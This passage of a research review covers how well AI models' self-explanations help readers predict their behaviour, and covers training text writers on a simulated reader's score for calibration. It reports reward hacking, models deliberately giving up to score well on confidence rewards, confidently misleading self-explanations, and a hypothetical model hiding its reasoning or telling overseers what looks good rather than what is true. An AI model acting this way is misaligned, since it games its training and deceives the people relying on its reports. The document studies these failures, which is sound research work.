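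In one case, it mattered whether readers saw a model's own explanation or another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation was based mainly on the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's was based on a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five readers predicted each model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

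Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict wrongly after seeing it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, with most of the larger models at 6% to 9%. The measure doesn't account for whether the readers would have been wrong anyway, so the explanations may not always have caused the errors. In one of the car dilemmas, the explanation clearly did. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were exchanged, it swerved into the men.

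### People as readers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test in January with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no general-knowledge question with GPT-4's answer, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a new question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

Hong and Roth made the new questions in seven ways, to see how much the method mattered. Three language models wrote some of them freely, and the rest followed fixed rules. Each method supplied 100 of the predictions:

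| How the new question was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% |
| Reversing an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Replacing a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changing a word such as "some" or "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Adding relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| All methods | 61.4% | 63.4% |

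An evaluator who used only the freely written questions would have concluded that explanations did not help people, while one who used only questions made by adding facts would have found a gain of six points. However, six points is six predictions, and the overall gain is 14 predictions out of 700, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy did. Some of the increase may come from considering each question twice, but it suggests that explanations can make people overconfident about what a model will do. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

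Two language models did the same task and gained much more, about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. The models could apparently decline to guess, and refusals seem to have counted as wrong, since the weaker model scored 40.5%, below chance, on one set of yes-or-no questions before seeing explanations. Part of its gain may therefore come from guessing more often. A model reader's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions that people answered, so a gain for model readers is weak evidence of a gain for people.

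### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested explanations of behaviour that arose by itself in ordinary use. They sampled 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts, most of them taken from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edited the prompts to find what caused it.

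In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies, so the original names had caused the mistake.

Readers judged a claim about each edit, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. The false claims were hard to spot because the agent had selected each one as plausible enough to test.

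The researchers then asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour. Five reader models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims with and without these explanations. The explanations did not make them more accurate. After the researchers trained the two Qwen models on the agent's reports, the new explanations helped weak readers but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to describe specific edits and their effects confidently, but often wrongly.

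Tools that read a model's internal activity did no better. Opus 4.8 gave a higher probability to a true claim than to a false one 81.4% of the time without them, and between 80.8% and 81.2% of the time with each of three such tools.

### How far the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that their results can all be right:

| | January | February | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | General-knowledge questions | Decisions about short descriptions | Unexpected behaviour in conversations |
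| Changed input | A related question | A similar case, mostly from real records | An edited prompt |
| Readers | 28 people and two models | Five models | Five models |
| What the reader sees without the explanation | A question and a short answer | A description and a short answer | The whole conversation |
| Gain from untrained models' explanations | 2 points for people, about 15 to 30 for models | 3.8 to 10.8 points | None |

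The choice of model doesn't explain the difference between February and August. Qwen3-8B was in both studies, and its explanations had a normalised gain of 29% in February. However, it could reason before answering in February but not in August.

The task probably matters most. An explanation can name the few features that count among the 13 listed in a heart patient's record, but a conversation has no such list. Karvonen and colleagues also chose behaviour that was hard to predict. The models might have better explained their ordinary behaviour in the same conversations.

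Stronger readers also have less to gain. In February, the three weaker readers improved by about 11 to 12 points and the two stronger ones by about 5. The stronger readers also achieved a smaller share of their possible improvement, about a quarter compared with about a third. But this can't explain the August result, since weak readers gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations either. A better reason may be that readers in August saw the model's full reply, which can reveal much of what an explanation would add.

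Model readers may also make little use of explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers had made mistakes in half of the test cases, so a reader that always gave the correct category would have scored 50%. Readers that saw only the task and the names of the categories scored over 70% on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the mistakes without any explanation. When the task was to identify people's professions, one explanation method listed words such as "teeth" as evidence for "dentist", while another listed words such as "Professor" as evidence against it. Readers averaged 71.2% with each method. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of a model's mistakes in the test, because they reveal more about that particular model.

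### What a gain proves

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as evidence of faithfulness. They argue that someone who knows a model's real criteria should be able to predict its answers to similar cases, so a faithful explanation should improve those predictions. But an explanation can improve predictions without describing the cause of the behaviour, so an improvement doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful.

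An explanation may help readers predict a model's behaviour by giving them information about the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) tested how well readers could predict models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Seeing Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points, and of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine, which would help readers predict the answer of any model that read the passage carefully.

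A false reason can also predict well if it usually goes together with the real one. Suppose the water model ignores nitrate and labels all well water unsafe. In the example above, the second sample had less nitrate but also came from a stream, so a reader who believed the nitrate explanation would correctly predict "safe". Lowering only the nitrate in the well sample would expose the error. Real records make the test more natural, but they may not include the comparison needed to separate two possible causes.

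Karvonen and colleagues found a similar case when they let Qwen3-8B reason before answering. They asked it to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. A reader relying on the stated reason would have predicted the model's choice perfectly in any test that kept the original order.

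Mayne and colleagues reply mainly with the experiment in which they replaced a model's explanations with another model's. If explanations helped only by providing general information, the replacements should have worked just as well, but they were slightly worse in every family. This is evidence that a small part of the gain is specific to each model. The larger, shared part may also be faithful. Two models that call a sample unsafe may both have relied on the nitrate, in which case each model's explanation is true of both.

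Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this in a different test. They trained two models on the same data about how one of them responded to edited prompts, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did.

Another reply is that usually nobody can observe the true cause, so predictions are the best available check. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, rather than an account of the model's internal computation. On this definition, the popularity explanation is false because it leads to a wrong prediction when the list changes. The objection then becomes an argument for more varied tests. Hong and Roth claim less for their January results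 and acknowledge that explanations can improve predictions even if they are persuasive stories made up afterwards.

The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" requires. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine tests of explanations that pick out important features of an input. One test keeps only those features and checks that the output stays the same, while another deletes them and checks that it changes. If a water sample has both too much nitrate and dangerous bacteria, the explanation "nitrate" passes the first test because nitrate alone makes the sample unsafe, but fails the second because the bacteria do too. They prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that evaluators must justify their choice of test by the explanation's purpose.

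Someone who was refused a loan and wants to know what to change needs an explanation that helps them predict the effect of realistic changes. A test like that of Mayne and colleagues measures this directly. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to test inputs that differ in race or sex, even if the average gain is high. In one of the income predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention race or marital status in its explanation, yet its answer changed when those details did. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning. Such a model might explain most of its decisions accurately and mislead readers only about the few that matter.

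## Training a writer on the reader's score

The reader's score can also serve as a reward. A developer has the writer produce many texts, tests a reader on each, and adjusts the writer so that texts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The writer then gets better at raising the score, which may not make its texts more helpful to people.

### Rewarding well-judged doubt

Band and colleagues introduced the first fully worked-out method of this kind in 2024. They wanted a writer that tells people how likely its claims are to be true. They call a writer linguistically calibrated for a given reader and set of questions if the reader's forecasts on those questions are calibrated after reading the text. The text can express doubt in percentages, in words or by listing alternatives, because the definition depends only on the resulting forecasts.

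The strictest version of the definition covers the whole forecast. When readers give three streams 70%, 20% and 10%, each stream has to be the right answer that often. The loosest version covers only the reader's top answer, but it still helps with some decisions. Suppose a reader loses 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.3 points for saying "I don't know". The reader should then answer whenever the top answer has more than a 70% chance of being right. If the top answers are calibrated, no other cut-off does better on average, and the reader can work out the average loss in advance.

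Training started from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and TriviaQA questions that a language model had turned into requests for a paragraph. It had three stages:

1. **Summary distillation.** Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Claude 2 merged each set into one paragraph that stated its confidence according to how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight named the north stream, the merged paragraph might give it 75%. Llama then learned to write such paragraphs directly from the request.
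2. **Building a surrogate reader.** Claude read paragraphs by this new model and made forecasts on 20,000 other questions. Two smaller models learned to imitate those forecasts.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The writer produced paragraphs for another 40,000 questions, and the surrogate reader's forecasts determined its reward.

The surrogate reader consists of two models. The first lists every answer to the question that the paragraph mentions. The second takes these answers one at a time and estimates the probability the paragraph assigns to each. Any answer not on the list gets a probability of zero. This is much cheaper than calling Claude for every paragraph, and Band and colleagues argue that it works because reading a clear list of answers and percentages isn't hard.

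The second model judges each answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 1. The reward therefore has a penalty for bad totals:

$$R = \ln \tilde f_y - 5\,\Big|1-\sum_{k}\tilde f_{k}\Big| + 5 - 0.1\,\ln\frac{\pi(z\mid q)}{\pi_0(z\mid q)}$$

Here $\tilde f_k$ is the surrogate's probability for answer $k$, $y$ is the right answer, $\pi$ is the writer and $\pi_0$ is the writer before reinforcement learning. Without the second term, the best paragraph would make the surrogate give every answer 100%. Suppose an honest forecast is one third for each of three streams, but a paragraph makes the surrogate give each of them 90%. The logarithm rises by 0.99, but the probabilities total 2.7, so the penalty is 8.5. The last term penalizes drift. It grows as the writer's paragraphs become less like those it wrote before this stage, which the surrogate was trained on.

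One test question asked which enzymes a certain cell process requires, and the right answer was the Rag GTPases. The trained writer gave them only 10%, behind two wrong answers at 70% and 20%. A writer rewarded only for correctness named the wrong enzymes without expressing doubt. Both paragraphs would mislead someone who wanted a single answer, but the log term, which treats probabilities below 0.0001 as 0.0001, would be −2.30 for the first and −9.21 for the second.

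### Why settled facts can teach doubt

Trivia questions can teach a writer to hedge, even though their answers are fixed and the ideal forecast always gives the right answer a probability of 100%. The writer would earn the most by stating every right answer with certainty, but it doesn't know which of its answers are wrong.

Suppose a writer answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 70 right but can't tell which, so it words all 100 with the same confidence. As in the earlier example of the two streams, the average log score is −0.61 if the wording leads readers to forecast 70%, and −1.39 if it leads them to forecast 99%. Training therefore pushes the writer towards the 70% wording. If the writer has some sign of which answers are more likely to be wrong, it scores higher by hedging those and stating the others firmly.

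Training on the reader's score works only while the writer doesn't know the answers to the questions. If training repeated the same questions until the writer had memorised the answers, expressing certainty would raise its score on those questions, and the habit could carry over to new ones. The test questions have to be new for this reason too.

### How well it worked

The main comparison is with a writer trained on the same TriviaQA data but rewarded only for including the right answer in its paragraph. Each cell gives the reader's accuracy, then the expected calibration error (ECE). Claude was the reader unless otherwise noted in the row.

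| Test | Rewarded for correctness | Summary distillation only | Distillation, then reader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| Science exams | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
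| Claims in biographies | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

Part of the gap between the first column and the other two comes from Band and colleagues' assumption that readers of an unhedged paragraph are 100% confident. In Claude's tests, this makes the ECE for these paragraphs equal to their error rate. Human readers did take such paragraphs this way. Comparing the last two columns is a fairer test of the reader's score, because both writers hedge. Adding the reward improved accuracy and calibration in every row, although the intervals for the two human ECE figures overlap.

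Calibration got worse as the subject moved further from trivia. On biomedical questions the trained writer was still far too confident. GPT-4 was given eight examples of hedged summaries and no training. It was much more accurate than the trained writer, with an ECE of 0.119 on TriviaQA and 0.281 on the biomedical questions. A strong model may need only good examples to reach similar calibration.

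In the biography test, a program split the text into claims and checked each against Wikipedia. Training had rewarded only the answer to one question per paragraph, so this test provides the best evidence that hedging spread to claims no question had tested.

The human test measures how people interpret a paragraph's wording, but not what they would learn from it. The readers saw the right answer along with the question and the paragraph, and reported the highest probability that the paragraph gave to any answer and whether that answer was right. Band and colleagues also recruited people who had passed tests on unambiguous examples, then removed five of the 15 because they disagreed too often with Claude. Even so, Claude evidently interprets some hedges differently from people. Its readings of the trained writer's confidence correlated at 0.626 with people's readings, compared with 0.886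 between people on a small shared sample.

The writer could also tell from the request almost exactly what its reader would be asked. One request was for a paragraph on the classic novel whose boy hero hides in an apple barrel aboard ship, and the question asked for the book's title. A request for a four-page report on a reservoir doesn't reveal the questions in this way, and the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for such reports.

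### Filtering training articles by simulated gain

A gentler way to use the score is to select training examples with it. *KnowledgeGain* did this for science news. A teacher model wrote several articles on each of 2,747 research abstracts, and the simulated reader, fitted to students' answers, estimated how much each article would teach. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then learned to imitate articles with a positive simulated gain. Qwen3-4B never received a reward for its own articles, so it could not search for texts that the simulated reader would overrate.

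The researchers then had people answer questions before and after reading articles on 20 topics. They compared the trained writer with the untrained base model, which drafted each article and then revised it. The trained writer scored higher on normalised gain (0.777 against 0.719, p = 0.048), but there was no statistically significant difference in plain gain (p = 0.695). Readers preferred the trained writer's articles in 87% of direct comparisons.

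A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and topics, gave stronger support for the normalised result (p = 0.015). It left out the 62 of 640 observations for which normalised gain was undefined. The same kind of analysis still found no clear difference in plain gain (p = 0.183).

These results are modest evidence that people learn slightly more from the trained writer's articles. They are much weaker evidence that the reader's score was responsible, because the two systems differed in more than the filter. Imitating the teacher's articles might have helped just as much without filtering. To find out, the researchers would have had to give people articles from a writer trained on all the selected articles, including those the filter removed.

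That comparison used only simulated readers. The average simulated gain was 0.149 without filtering and 0.168 with it. With six questions per article, the difference is about one extra correct answer for every nine articles. The same simulator had picked the training articles, so part of this small difference may reflect the simulator's quirks.

### Failures that researchers have observed

The clearest failures come from training models to state confidence in their own answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues trained small models to answer a question and give a confidence level. The reward depended on the stated confidence and on whether the answer was right.

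When the reward was only a proper score for the stated confidence, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four question sets, since an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence scores perfectly. The remedy that Damani and colleagues used, a point for a correct answer, guards against this only if the penalties for poor calibration aren't too large. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on questions about supplied documents, some of which the researchers had removed:

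| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double Brier score, an honest attempt is worth making only if the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. With the log score, the threshold is the 65% calculated earlier. Consistent with this, accuracy under the double Brier reward fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

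The theory didn't predict how far each model would go toward giving up. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the same log reward lowered accuracy only from 95.4% to 93.9% on easy problems and from 32.3% to 27.5% on hard ones. On another set, DeepMath-103K, the model gave up entirely. Tan and colleagues also show how to build rewards that are safe in theory. The main requirement is that the expected reward for an honest answer never falls as the chance of being right rises. Models trained with such rewards mostly stayed about as accurate as those rewarded for correctness alone.

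The reward that Band and colleagues used is also a log score, but this trick doesn't work on it because it depends on the probability that the reader gives to the right answer, whatever the writer says. If the writer gives up, that probability stays at zero and the log score is the worst possible. The trick would work again if readers each named one answer to an open-ended question and their confidence in it, and the writer were rewarded only for how well that confidence matched their accuracy. The writer could then earn full marks with a text that leaves all readers guessing, as long as they know they are guessing.

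Band and colleagues encountered some reward hacking and found that adding the constant 5 to their formula reduced it. A constant can't change which paragraph has the highest score, so it must have affected the training process. They don't describe how the writer had been exploiting the reward.

Band and colleagues also observed a shift towards vagueness. Even before reinforcement learning, the hedging writers' biographies had a higher share of true claims than those of the writer rewarded for correctness, which they attributed to a larger share of less precise claims. The trained writer's paragraph on *Treasure Island*, for instance, ends by stating with certainty that the tale is beloved "by generations of readers", whichever book it is. Such a claim is unlikely to be wrong but tells the reader almost nothing. Since the shift was already present after summary distillation, the reader's score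 can't be its only cause.

Karvonen and colleagues found a related failure with a different kind of training. Models trained on reports about their own behaviour learned to give confident explanations that misled strong readers.

### Failures to expect under stronger training

Several other failures are plausible, but none of these experiments tested for them.

A writer that never sees an exam can still learn what kinds of questions to expect. *KnowledgeGain* used the same mix of question types for every article. One true-or-false question was whether volcanic products between basalt and rhyolite are common at Yellowstone. The trained writer's article said they are absent, while the untrained system's article didn't. This may be better reporting, or the writer may have learned that exams often test such statements. Testing readers with questions by a new author, in a different format, would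 help distinguish these explanations.

Training on the reader's score can teach the writer to list facts. Suppose one question in 50 is about the year the dam opened, and stating the year improves the score on that question by 2. Including the year then adds 0.04 to the expected score. If there is no penalty for length, every fact with any chance of appearing in a question is worth adding, and the highest-scoring report is a long list. A surrogate reader wouldn't tire of the list as a human would. A length limit forces the writer to choose among facts, but it will still choose them by how likely they are to be on the exam.

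**Swaying a model reader.** The surrogate sometimes misjudges paragraphs, and training favours those it scores too highly. Suppose a developer picks the best of 16 drafts by the surrogate's score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner's score will be about 1.77 standard deviations above the average draft's. Human readers' scores will put it only $1.77\rho$ standard deviations above average, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If $\rho = 0.3$, that is 0.53. Reinforcement learning can do worse, because it may lead the writer to texts unlike any that the surrogate learned from, where the correlation could vanish.

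A certain layout or stock phrase might make the surrogate overconfident without affecting people. Zhu and colleagues tested a dense shorthand that works for models and fails for people, though it wasn't produced by training a writer on a reader's score. To guard against such effects, Band and colleagues penalised drift and, from the five versions of the writer with the highest surrogate scores, kept the one with the lowest ECE when Claude was the reader. The final writer's ECE was about the same with Claude (0.108) and with people (0.116), so its calibration wasn't limited to the surrogate.

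**Neglecting what no question covers.** If no training question concerns the dam's history, neither a false date there nor a sentence too vague to be wrong lowers the score. The drift penalty discourages large changes from the original style, but it doesn't reward accuracy. *KnowledgeGain* similarly warns that a writer might sacrifice nuance and scientific caution to make its articles easier to answer questions from. It also predicts that training directly on the score could overfit to generated questions or to quirks of the simulator, and it leaves such training to future work.

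### Rewarding every sentence without a reader

Checking each sentence, without a reader, is one way to cover the whole text. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. A fact-checking model compared each sentence with evidence about the subject and scored its accuracy on the same scale. The reward, a log score, was highest when the model's confidence matched the accuracy score.

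They tried two kinds of training. In one, the model wrote answers and earned the reward directly. In the other, it learned to prefer sentences labelled with the checker's scores over the same sentences with random wrong scores. The table shows the average squared error of the confidence scores, multiplied by 100, for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Mixed topics | Biographies | Popular entities |
|---|---|---|---|
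| Comparing several sampled answers | 14.5 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Imitating the checker's scores | 8.9 | 16.6 | 19.4 |
| Direct reward | 6.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Learned preferences | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10.3 |

The models had trained only on the mixed topics, so the skill carried over to new subjects. The answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before, and Zhang and colleagues report no signs of reward hacking.

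Checking sentences fixes one weakness of the reader's score, since an error in the dam's history now affects the reward even if nobody would ask about it. But it doesn't measure whether the sentences are worth reading. "The dam is an important structure" is true, so the writer can safely mark it 10. A false sentence marked 0 also earns the full confidence reward, because the method rewards flagging errors and doesn't penalise making them. Zhang and colleagues add a reward for informativeness to counter such behaviour, which again raises the question of what readers need to know.

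The sentence-level reward treats a 7 as 70%, whereas Band and colleagues' reward depends on how the reader interprets the wording. The first is easier for a program to use, but the second could in principle teach a writer to use words that its audience understands correctly, provided that the reader in training interprets them as that audience does.

### Choosing a text by how well people predict with it

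The methods described so far use the reader's score to train the writer. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes using something very similar to choose what people should believe when they answer questions that nobody can yet check.

Suppose a town has years of data on its reservoir and wants to predict what will happen after the climate changes. The usual approach is to train a neural network on the past and apply it to the future. How the network extends the pattern depends on details of its design and training, which have little to do with what a sensible person would conclude from the same data. Christiano considers this a safety problem. One reason, explained in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, is that where people can't check the answers, a network may learn to give whichever ones look best to them, since on checkable questions this earns the same reward as giving true answers.

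Christiano's alternative is to search for a text $Z$ that contains the lessons of the past data in a form people can use. *Notes on Learning the Prior* expresses the search as finding the text that maximises

$$\log P_H(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, Z),$$

where $D$ is the past data and $P_H$ stands for a person's probabilities. The second term is the total log score of someone who consults $Z$ while predicting the known answers. The first is how plausible that person finds $Z$ before seeing the data.

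The plausibility term prevents $Z$ from being a list of the answers. Suppose the data record which of ten equally likely ranges a reservoir's level fell in on each of 1,000 days. Listing all the answers would remove the uncertainty, but a person would have given that list a probability of one in $10^{1000}$, a penalty of 3,322 bits. A rule about rainfall and consumption might have a penalty of 50 bits and leave 1 bit of uncertainty per day, for a total of 1,050 bits. The rule therefore scores better, and unlike the list, it also applies to next year.

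People would then use $Z$ to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network would learn to imitate them and answer the rest. This network resembles a surrogate reader. It doesn't have to extend the pattern from past to future, because people with $Z$ have already done so. Christiano would prefer $Z$ to represent a probability-weighted range of hypotheses rather than a single best one.

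Christiano accepted some of the objections that readers raised to the post. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that imitating a random sample guarantees good behaviour only on average. A network that gave a disastrous answer once in ten million questions would probably pass training and still do harm later. Christiano agreed, and said the proposal was meant to leave only this problem for other methods to solve. He also conceded that an image classifier built this way would still be vulnerable to pictures designed to fool it.

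Charlie Steiner asked what would stop the network from storing facts itself, or $Z$ from turning into patterns that only the network could use. Christiano answered that the network is trained to predict what a person would say given $Z$, not the true outcome. Storing extra facts would therefore not help the network match its target, and $Z$ is useful only for helping people predict.

The most serious difficulty is the size of $Z$. To match an ordinary network, it would have to hold everything useful that the network had learned. Christiano at first imagined something like a library, which people would consult through other models that summarised it or debated its contents. A person may be able to make one prediction from a small part of a library, but judging whether the whole library is plausible is much harder. A false claim in an unread volume could go unnoticed. About a year later, Christiano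 wrote that he had moved away from this idea and that $Z$ would probably have to look quite like the network's own weights. People would then need a way to read a neural network before they could use $Z$.
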